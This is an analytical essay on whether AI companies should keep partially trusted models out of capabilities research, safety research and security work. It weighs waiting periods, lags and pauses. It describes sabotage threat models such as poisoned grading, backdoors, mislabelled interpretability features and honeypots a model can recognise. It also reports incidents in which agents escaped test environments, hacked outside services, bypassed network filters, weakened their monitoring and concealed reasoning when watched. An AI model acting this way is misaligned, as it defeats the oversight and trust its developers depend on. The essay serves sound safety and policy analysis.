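# Whether AI companies can keep partially trusted models out of AI research, safety research and security work

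## The work in question and why sabotage there would matter most

AI companies do much of their own work with the models they build. Models now write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's researchers give models research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Anthropic also uses models to look for security flaws and to run studies on how to supervise other AI systems. Nobody can yet show that these models would behave as intended in every situation that arises in this work. A model that deliberately did the work badly could compromise later models, so some people have asked whether a company should keep a model out of such work until it has better reason to trust it.

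A rule of that kind, called a domain restriction, bars a model from one sort of work inside the company but allows others, such as answering customers or drafting contracts. People who take the danger seriously disagree about how much work to bar, and some would instead limit what a model may do without a human's approval.

The question came up almost in passing in July 2025, under a post on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of argument about AI risk. The post was Gary Marcus's *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* (2025). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, reasoned that a system which cannot keep to the rules of chess has no hope of keeping to anything like Asimov's laws of robotics. He pointed to reports that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, struggled with the rules of chess even though it could explain them. Perhaps, he concluded, people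 should "pause widespread rollout of Generative AI in safety-critical domains" until models follow rules far more reliably. He had the military and infrastructure in mind. One commenter agreed that nobody should put untested systems into such domains, but doubted that anyone had started. Another then asked whether AI R&D and datacenter security count as safety-critical domains. (AI R&D, for research and development, means all the research and engineering that goes into building models, whatever its aim.)

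The commenter who asked was thinking of insider threats, the harm that people can do to an organisation because they have legitimate access to it. If a company has many capable agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, writing its code and monitoring its datacenters, those agents are in roughly the same position as employees. They could sabotage their successors, or the alignment and security work around them, which might eventually lead to a misaligned system far more capable than people. That system would still be inside the datacenter, but the commenter thought the time to intervene was before that point. The reply was that both categories were too broad and that everything depends on how a company uses the model.

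Marcus's premise matters little here because his evidence was about incompetence in the models of mid-2025, and sabotage takes competence. Another commenter under the same post was more worried about a system that can follow rules but has no inner motive to follow the moral ones.

### What models do inside the companies

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public also has access to it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use the term more narrowly, for systems available only to the organisation that developed them. The wider sense is more useful here because a company keeps using a model after releasing it, and the internal copy may have different safeguards and wider permissions. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because the labour of their own AI researchers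 is the scarcest and most valuable they could automate. According to Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, the most powerful systems already spend months in internal use before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal Anthropic model, known only as Model 2, that the company has no plans to release.

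The usual measure of how much these models do is the share of code they write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts that share at more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched a preview of its coding tool Claude Code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* notes that Google's engineers review that code. It also reports that some teams at Google DeepMind use Claude Code alongside Google's own models, so the model used in a company's research may be one that another company trained.

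These percentages depend heavily on what is counted. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was more like 50% of merged lines. The current figure of more than 80% is also for merged lines, and Anthropic's leaders say 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Google's figure covers all of Google, most of which does not build AI models, so it is only loose evidence about AI research there. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

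The research that models do bears more directly on sabotage. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic has also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97%. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring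 rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026 the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below total human labour, but by mid-August agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still direct the work. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

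Claude now reviews much of the code it writes at Anthropic. Human code review has become a bottleneck there, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. When the company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

### A route to harm in each kind of work

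This work falls roughly into three kinds, by aim. Capabilities research aims to make future models more capable. Safety research, which includes alignment research, aims to make models behave as intended or to find out whether they do. Security work protects a company's computers, monitoring systems and model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model. Research sabotage means deliberately slowing research or making its results wrong while seeming to help. It would take a different form in each kind of work.

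In capabilities research, a model could shape the training of its successor. Training pushes a model towards whatever its grader scores highly, so a model that writes the grading code or labels the examples could introduce a small, steady bias that changes what the next model becomes, without any single grade looking wrong. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain cue. Acharya and Delaney call this "successor sabotage". The access this requires is already common. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude had worked through the running jobs and confirmed a fix. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened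 downstream. Because the scenarios were experimental, they are fair evidence of what models can do but much weaker evidence of how models would behave in a real training run.

Evan Hubinger's *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024) gives the fullest account of how a model could sabotage safety research. It imagines a company that uses a model heavily for its alignment experiments and has humans approve each action. Unknown to anyone, training on long research tasks has given the model a goal its makers did not intend, and the model acts to preserve that goal. When it does interpretability work, which studies what goes on inside a model, it gives innocent labels to internal features connected with its own deception. It also writes honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a staged chance to misbehave undetected, and it writes them so that it can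 recognise them later. It adds bugs that make some safety methods look more successful than they were. The company finds a few of these problems but takes them for ordinary model mistakes, and when it has the model check its own work, the model approves it. If the company bases its release decision on those experiments, it releases a model that honest experiments would have exposed.

This requires a model to know when it is studying itself and to stick to one plan across many copies that may be unable to communicate. Hubinger placed that level of ability substantially beyond the models of 2024, at around human level and below superintelligence.

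Sabotaging security work is a shorter path to harm. A model that maintains access controls, or reads logs for signs of intrusion, could leave a gap. Hubinger considers a model that weakens security until its weights are very likely to be stolen by outsiders, who could then run it without the company's safeguards. A gap could also hide activity inside the company. Acharya and Delaney describe an "internal rogue deployment", in which a model makes unauthorised copies of itself on company servers. The evaluation group METR, which had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal version of this. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that its own agents had,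 for whatever reason, compromised its research infrastructure.

### Why the harm outlasts the model

Much of the harm a model might do stops when the company switches it off. If a model gives a customer bad advice, the company can correct or withdraw the model to protect later customers. But a successor trained on tampered data carries the fault in its weights, and it may then help train the next model. A false safety result also has lasting effects, because people rely on it when they decide how far to trust later models built by the same methods.

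Hubinger describes this as a difference between proximate and root causes. If AI ever takes control from people, he expects the system that does it to be far more intelligent than the ones he is writing about. But he thinks things will probably have gone wrong earlier, around the time people hand alignment research over to AI. Anthropic has described a similar possible future, in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. In the same passage, Anthropic says the opposite could also happen, with models proving aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed.

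A company that discovers the tampering can, in principle, repair most of this damage by rerunning the experiment, or by discarding the successor and training another. Stolen weights are an exception, since the company can't undo the theft. The harm lasts mainly because nobody notices it, and the tests and monitors that might reveal it are products of the same safety and security work that the saboteur has been doing.

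### What "partially trusted" covers

A partially trusted model behaves well in most of the settings where people have observed it, but nobody has established that it would behave well when the stakes are high. Today's leading models fit that description fairly well. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported.

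The label "partially trusted" covers two kinds of model. The first misbehaves fairly often but without an overall aim, for example by cheating on a test or reporting a job as finished when it is not. The second almost never misbehaves, but would do so deliberately if the stakes were high enough. This second kind is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend while appearing cooperative.

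Testing works well against models that misbehave at random but badly against models that choose when to misbehave. If a model misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks, the chance that it gets through 500 independent tests without a lapse is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%, so a clean record is good evidence against that kind of fault. A model that holds back whenever it suspects a test or thinks it has too little to gain will pass nearly all 500, and nearly all of the next 5,000, so its record will look the same as a trustworthy model's. Random misbehavior can still damage research, particularly if the errors all make the result look better, but it leaves plenty of evidence.

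Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, makes a similar distinction. It found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals in the company's models and a limited amount of "context-dependent misalignment", bad behaviour that appears in some situations and not in others. Real incidents do not always fit one category. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a case that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into their grader. The agents worked together and sacrificed themselves for the group, so this was much more than a series of unconnected lapses. Yet they seem to have been partly seeking a better score, which is very different from carrying out a patient plan to corrupt their successors.

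### The plans to automate this work

AI companies are handing over more of this work to their models. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first stage, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The plan extends beyond capabilities research. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," the company writes, and it hopes that more capable systems will also help defend against dangerous AI agents. It admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same.

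Anthropic says that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that the trend points towards a model able to design and develop its own successor. It gives no date for this and says it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

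AI companies are now automating their most sensitive work, so keeping partially trusted models out of it would slow progress. OpenAI gives safety as one of its reasons for automating research, because it thinks automated researchers could help solve alignment. A company that barred partially trusted models from safety research would also lose that help for as long as its doubts about them lasted.

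## The case for excluding such models from all three kinds of work

The argument for excluding partially trusted models starts from ordinary engineering practice. Aviation regulators demand far more evidence about the software that controls an aircraft than about the software that plays films to its passengers. Even if nobody has found a fault in the flight software, its maker has to show that it works before the aircraft can fly. An AI company could treat its most sensitive work the same way, keeping a partially trusted model out of capabilities research, safety research and security work until someone makes a good case for letting it in.

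One commenter under *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* suggested writing such a rule into regulation. Anyone who wanted to use a model in a safety-critical job would need an affirmative safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk would be no higher than with the reasonable alternative. Another commenter said that using a model to speed up a hospital's paperwork isn't safety-critical, but connecting one to a surgical robot is. A hospital that accepts this distinction gives up very little, since most of what it wants from a model is help with paperwork.

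Unlike a faulty aircraft part, a scheming model might try to pass its inspection. Banks guard against that kind of problem by not letting the person who keeps the books audit them, however honest that person seems. In an AI company, safety research determines how far people trust the models, and security work maintains the monitors and permissions that constrain them. A model that might undermine its overseers should do neither. It should also be kept out of capabilities research, partly because that work requires access to computing power and model weights. *Companies’ safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*, a 2024 post, warns that models developing AI could use these to run AI systems that nobody monitors.

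Another of Marcus's commenters replied that humans don't follow rules reliably either, yet safety-critical work depends on them. Organisations cope by having people check one another's decisions, the commenter argued, and could have models do the same. But a second person usually has no reason to cover for the first, and a company can't assume the same of two copies of one model. In a hypothetical example from the 2024 post, one copy writes code with a subtle security flaw, another reviews the code and leaves out the tests that would expose it, and a third uses the flaw to take control of a computer in the datacenter. A company that barred the model only from capabilities research could still use it to review code for security.

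### Expected loss by kind of work

Simple arithmetic shows how much a rule like this could achieve. For each kind of work, the expected loss is:

expected loss = number of tasks × chance of sabotage × chance it goes unnoticed × damage

The total is the sum over all kinds of work. (This treats sabotage that somebody notices as harmless, which is a simplification.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gives a model 10,000 tasks a month. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging any given task, sensitive or not, and each act of sabotage has a 1 in 2 chance of going unnoticed. Unnoticed sabotage does 1 unit of damage in ordinary work and 1,000 units in sensitive work. The table compares a company where 2% of the tasks are sensitive with one where 60% are, as an AI developer might have.

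| | 2% of tasks sensitive | 60% of tasks sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive tasks | 200 | 6,000 |
| Expected loss from sensitive tasks | 100 | 3,000 |
| Expected loss from other tasks | 4.9 | 2 |
| Share of expected loss that barring the model removes | 95% | 99.9% |
| Share of tasks the company must do without the model | 2% | 60% |

A hospital or a bank is similar to the organization in the left-hand column, which can remove about 95% of its expected loss and still use the model for 98% of its tasks. The AI developer removes nearly all of its expected loss but gives up most of its use of the model.

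Per task, though, the rule is just as worthwhile for the AI developer, since each barred task removes half a unit of expected loss in either column. The developer has thirty times as many of these tasks because the dangerous work is its main business, so both the danger from the tasks and the inconvenience of barring them are thirty times as great.

The formula also leaves out the value of the model's help. Barring a model from a task makes sense when the expected loss exceeds that value, and for an AI developer the sensitive tasks are probably among the most valuable. The number of such tasks is also growing. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. A company that makes this comparison itself may also get the answer wrong, because it would bear all the losses from the rule, including any competitive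 disadvantage, while everyone else would bear much of the damage from a misaligned successor.

The 95% figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal chances. A scheming model would probably save its sabotage for the work where it mattered most. If it were ten times as likely to sabotage a sensitive task as any other, the rule would remove 99.5% of the expected loss in the left-hand column. Close monitoring would lower the figure. If sabotage of sensitive work were a hundred times less likely to go unnoticed, total expected loss would fall from 104.9 units to 5.9 without barring the model from anything, and a ban would then remove only 17% of what remained. So the case for exclusion is strongest if people can't monitor sensitive work well, because restricting autonomy instead relies on that monitoring.

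The arithmetic also assumes that whoever takes over the barred tasks does no harm. People make mistakes, and removing a model can remove a safeguard, such as Anthropic's automated code reviewer. An AI company could instead give some of the barred work to an older, weaker model. The 2024 post on safety plans uses "trusted" for models that people strongly believe aren't scheming, largely because they aren't capable enough to do it. For work given to such a model, the company would lose only the newest model's advantage over the older one, which is a good deal less than losing AI help altogether.

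### Exclusion by default and exclusion on evidence

Under the rule as described so far, the model stays out until somebody shows that it should be let in. A company could instead let the model in and remove it if evidence of misbehaviour appears. The company gives up much less this way as long as nothing goes wrong, and this approach is closer to what companies do now.

A scheming model can keep its record clean, so a clean record doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes what safety testers found with OpenAI's Astra. The model could tell that it was in a test around half the time. When the testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

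Exclusion by default runs into the same difficulty later. If tests can't reveal that a model is untrustworthy, they can't show that it is trustworthy either, so the company may never have grounds to lift the ban. Meanwhile, the temptation to lift it grows. One of Marcus's commenters worried about an "alignment uncanny valley", in which failures become rare enough that people want to hand over sensitive tasks but nobody can reliably push the failure rate towards zero. There is no agreed list of the evidence needed to approve an AI model, as there is for aircraft software, so in practice a company might lift a default ban because it had lost patience.

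A company that excludes models based on evidence also needs a plan for what to do when it finds that evidence. The most detailed proposal covers a company that catches a model scheming when the model is already in regular use. The evidence would have to be serious, such as the model trying hard to escape or sabotaging research during normal work. The company would then disclose this publicly and halt virtually all use of that model and every other model at least as capable. It could bring any of them back, even for internal use, only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety and no conflict of interest believed this was the company's best way to reduce risk. If the government had appointed a suitable group, the company would have to use that one. Before bringing any model back, the company would also have to publish the decision, the reasons and the names of the group's members.

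Halting nearly all use goes well beyond research and security work. It makes sense if one model's scheming is a reason to doubt the others, since the company probably trained them in similar ways. The rule would apply even if the company thought it had found and fixed the cause, which is when it would most want to keep using the models. The proposal describes all this as the bare minimum for a reasonable company, but its author doubts that companies that deploy models they know to be scheming would do it.

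OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some idea of how exclusion on evidence works without an independent group. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company then added safeguards, tested them and restored limited access, all on its own judgement.

In July, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services. OpenAI (2026) said in an update that it had deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company also paused some of its training for two weeks but continued with other research and with its products.

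The case closest to disclose-and-halt came in September. An agent in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. An alert went off, but the run did not stop automatically, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI abandoned that run for good and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

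OpenAI disclosed the incident and halted a great deal of work, even though the agent was apparently looking for the answer to a search question, which is less serious than sabotaging research. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and did so on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. To test its repaired defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

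The agents were plainly useful, which is awkward for anyone who wants models out of security work altogether. But relying on them is also the kind of arrangement that advocates of exclusion warn about. A scheming agent could have reported nine ways out and hidden a tenth, and the number of flaws it reported would have looked like evidence of good faith. Within a week of the restart, two OpenAI agents doing routine coding work had weakened the system meant to monitor them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

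A company that finds evidence against a model can also cancel its launch, which protects customers but doesn't by itself keep the model out of the company's own research. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model reportedly showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

### Pausing AI R&D altogether

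If models were barred from research, people would still build more capable models, though more slowly, and each new one would raise the same doubts as the last. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the best course is to pause AI R&D itself as soon as possible (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Lifland's main reason is that safety research needs more time. The group does not think people are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI system far more capable than humans, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which it calls nebulous. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably couldn't slow down for long enough without an international agreement.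 An early pause would buy some time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating one. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want development to restart as slowly as possible without letting China win. It also likes the idea of a waiting period before a new model may do capabilities research, but thinks this alone would not slow progress enough.

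The group's proposed agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor describes as a temporary joint pause of frontier AI research by the United States and China. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, Rodriguez and Cox describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more open development. The extra time would go towards solving alignment, spreading the benefits of AI and keeping a few people from gaining unprecedented power. The last two aims are unrelated to sabotage and would still matter if every model were perfectly trustworthy.

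Amodei, whose essay Lifland was answering, thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Lifland disagree most sharply about how long alignment will take. If a short slowdown and a lot of help from AI are enough, a long pause needlessly gives up years of benefits. The case for exclusion gives a reason to discount that help. If nobody can check whether models are doing safety research honestly, a company can't safely count on them to speed up alignment.

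Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a single leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would resume if others did not follow. This pause is much more modest than what the AI Futures Project wants. It is also easier to define, because the company can describe it in terms of its own teams and projects.

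### Harm from the work that remains

A model that misbehaves can also do damage outside these three kinds of work. One of Marcus's commenters, who supported keeping models out of safety-critical domains, conceded that misalignment in a very capable model could still have very bad results. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

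The simplest answer is that the rule only has to remove the worst of the danger. In the example where 2% of tasks are sensitive, about 5% of the expected loss remains, which the company can handle with ordinary precautions. Similarly, a bank vault is worth having even though the bank still loses money to card fraud.

That answer works as long as models can't do serious damage while doing ordinary tasks, and recent incidents make this doubtful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the July intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Those models were in a test environment, and the agent that reached the chatbot in September was in training. Barring the models from doing research would not have prevented either incident, because they were the ones being studied. A company that bars a model from safety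 research still has to train and test it. Pausing frontier training would remove some of the risk this creates.

A model with an ordinary job may also be able to reach sensitive systems. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the ordinary tasks in the example gave the model a way into the company's training code or its monitors, where sabotage would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected loss from ordinary work would rise from 4.9 units to about 54, and barring the model from sensitive work would remove 65% of the total expected loss instead of 95%. To restore the 95% reduction, the company would have to close off those routes with separate networks and narrow permissions for every model, including those that only draft contracts.

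## The case for restricting capabilities research only

A company could also bar a partially trusted model from capabilities research only. It would lose the model's help in building more capable successors, but could still use it to study alignment and look for security holes. The company would give up much less than if it barred the model from all three kinds of work. Anthropic began trying a mild form of this restriction on November 30, 2026, when it adopted a waiting period that keeps a new model out of capabilities research for a set number of days.

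### How a waiting period works

For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model covered by its rule, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to a passage from Amodei's second essay quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) notes that alignment, safety and security work are exempt, so staff can use the model for those from the first day.

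Suppose Anthropic finishes training such a model on March 1 and keeps it out of capabilities research until March 15. Until then, engineers can use the new model to search the company's servers for security holes, but have to use an older one to speed up the next training run. Older models continue to do capabilities research, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the previous one for two weeks.

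A few details could make the rule weaker than it looks. Companies improve their models in small steps as well as large ones, and somebody has to decide which steps advance the frontier. When Lifland estimated the effects of a longer wait, he assumed it would apply to every incremental improvement, which he called a generous assumption. The waiting period also starts only when training ends, and a model may be very capable some time before that. Finally, the rule would barely affect a company that already tests new models for two weeks before giving them to its researchers.

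Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier company for models with significantly greater capabilities. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but Häggström points out that Amodei is not willing to adopt the longer period without guarantees that competitors will too.

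Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter training data and to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which could build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. AI can't do that yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon and that any company would be reckless to let it. He wants a principled line between these extremes. A waiting period provides one without anyone having to decide how much automation is too much, because in every cycle the newest model has to wait before it starts building its replacement.

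The cycle already seems to be speeding up. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of that came from models assisting researchers rather than working alone.

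A fixed wait slows development more when each generation of models takes less time to produce. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8%. If it takes one month, the wait adds up to 47%, and if it takes two weeks, the wait could double it. These are upper limits because people and older models keep working in the meantime. The rule therefore slows development little at present and most if AI starts rapidly improving itself, which is the case it is meant for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that people who doubt this will happen have little reason to object, because the rule would barely matter if they are right.

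Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI from taking control after six more generations of Claude, and that nobody makes progress during each wait. On those assumptions, the rule would delay that point by 84 days, and the proposed legal period would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. But the assumptions are very favourable to the rule, and the AI Futures Project's modelling gives considerably shorter delays. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

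### Longer lags and capability caps

In August 2026, after about a week of brainstorming, the AI Futures Project tentatively proposed stricter rules. Under the strictest, the government would forbid companies to use any AI in AI R&D. The group considers it more sustainable to let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The government could instead cap the capability of models used for this work, measured by a combined benchmark score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

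Under a nine-month lag, the models that do research keep improving but stay nine months behind the frontier. A fixed cap would stop them from improving. The group thinks a single country could sustain a fixed cap only if it was fairly high, and suggests that the government might raise it over time.

| Rule | Models it restricts | When the restriction ends | Is safety research exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
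| Anthropic's experiment | New models that advance the frontier | 14 days after training | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | After 60 to 90 days, or later if an agency decides | Yes |
| Nine-month lag | All models newer than that | Nine months after training | Preferably |
| Capability cap | All models above a set score | If the government raises the cap | Preferably |
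| No AI in AI R&D | All models | When the government lifts the rule | Preferably |

The group says a lag would slow progress and also postpone the point at which models can sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. Doing either without getting caught requires a certain level of ability, which Hubinger put at around human level. Suppose the first model with that ability finishes training in January 2028. Without a lag, it could be working on its successor within days. Under a nine-month lag, the newest model allowed to do that work in January would be one from April 2027, which lacked the ability, and the January model could not start until October. The January model might also arrive later, because the lag would have slowed the research leading up to it.

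By October, that model is no more trustworthy, but because of the lag, people have had nine months to study it before it can do much harm. The group expects that companies would often release models to the public before using them for their own AI R&D, the reverse of current practice, so people could also learn from plenty of ordinary use. That use would reveal random faults but would do much less to expose a scheming model.

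Fourteen days is too short for most of this study. A lag of any length also protects only the work it applies to, so if safety research is exempt, the January model can begin sabotaging it in January.

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It worries that companies would pass off capabilities work as safety work, a risk that depends on how well anyone can tell the two apart. Dropping the exemptions would also help with a separate problem, which is that a model might sabotage real safety research. The group still prefers to keep the exemptions because dropping them would hurt safety research.

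### Why safety and security work stays open

Slowing AI down does little good unless people use the time. Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks people can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment.

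A little algebra shows why the exemption matters to this argument. Suppose models are K units of capability short of some dangerous level. Capabilities research advances by c units a month and safety research by s units. Models reach the dangerous level after K/c months, and by then:

safety progress = s × K / c

If K is 12 and both kinds of research advance by one unit a month, people have a year and make 12 units of safety progress. A rule that halves the speed of capabilities research alone gives them two years and 24 units. If the rule halves the speed of both, they still have two years but make only 12 units.

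The formula understates the case for a broader ban, because some useful things need time more than they need AI. Amodei himself mentions public deliberation about how society should use the technology. The formula also gives a unit of safety research the same value whether or not a model helped with it, which is in doubt when the model is only partially trusted.

The argument for using these models in security work is more immediate, because an outsider with a capable model may find vulnerabilities in a company's software before the company does. If the company keeps its own best model out of the search, it gives attackers an advantage. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

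According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of them found by its own models. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as saying that the number is typical of what AI is finding across the industry, and that Anthropic intends to use "our best models" to find and fix more. The Straits Times links the work to Anthropic's separate decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which helped the company move people into security and monitoring.

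The 18,000 fixes are decent evidence that a company can make good use of a delay. They are weaker evidence of how secure Anthropic has become, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

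### How good models are at safety research

The exemption also assumes that new models are good at safety research, and they are good at some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, which had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability.

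The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the researchers had held back, to audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. The methods also outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, so Chen and colleagues suggested that such agents may not need expert guidance.

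That conclusion applies to faults that researchers can already measure. An agent can try many methods against a benchmark and keep whichever ones raise the score. This approach is poorly suited to scheming, because a scheming model would also try to score well.

Anthropic has also automated much of its search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding as many weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and completed the goal in October, almost three months early. This task also has a clear measure of success, which is whether a jailbreak gets past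 the filter.

Judging which research is worth doing is a different skill and is harder to measure, because a proposal's worth may not be clear until someone has carried it out. Researchers have begun to test models on this skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and *rTaste* (2026) evaluates the early-stage judgement of research agents.

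The best evidence that new models are good at safety research comes from tasks in which people had chosen the problem and the measure of success. A model that also chose the projects could hide sabotage more easily, because if it recommended a weak line of research, its overseers might assume it had made a mistake.

### A new model in the work that is hardest to check

During the two weeks when people know least about a new model, the exemption lets it do safety research and security work but not capabilities research. This order is odd, because a cautious employer would normally start a newcomer on work where mistakes are easy to notice.

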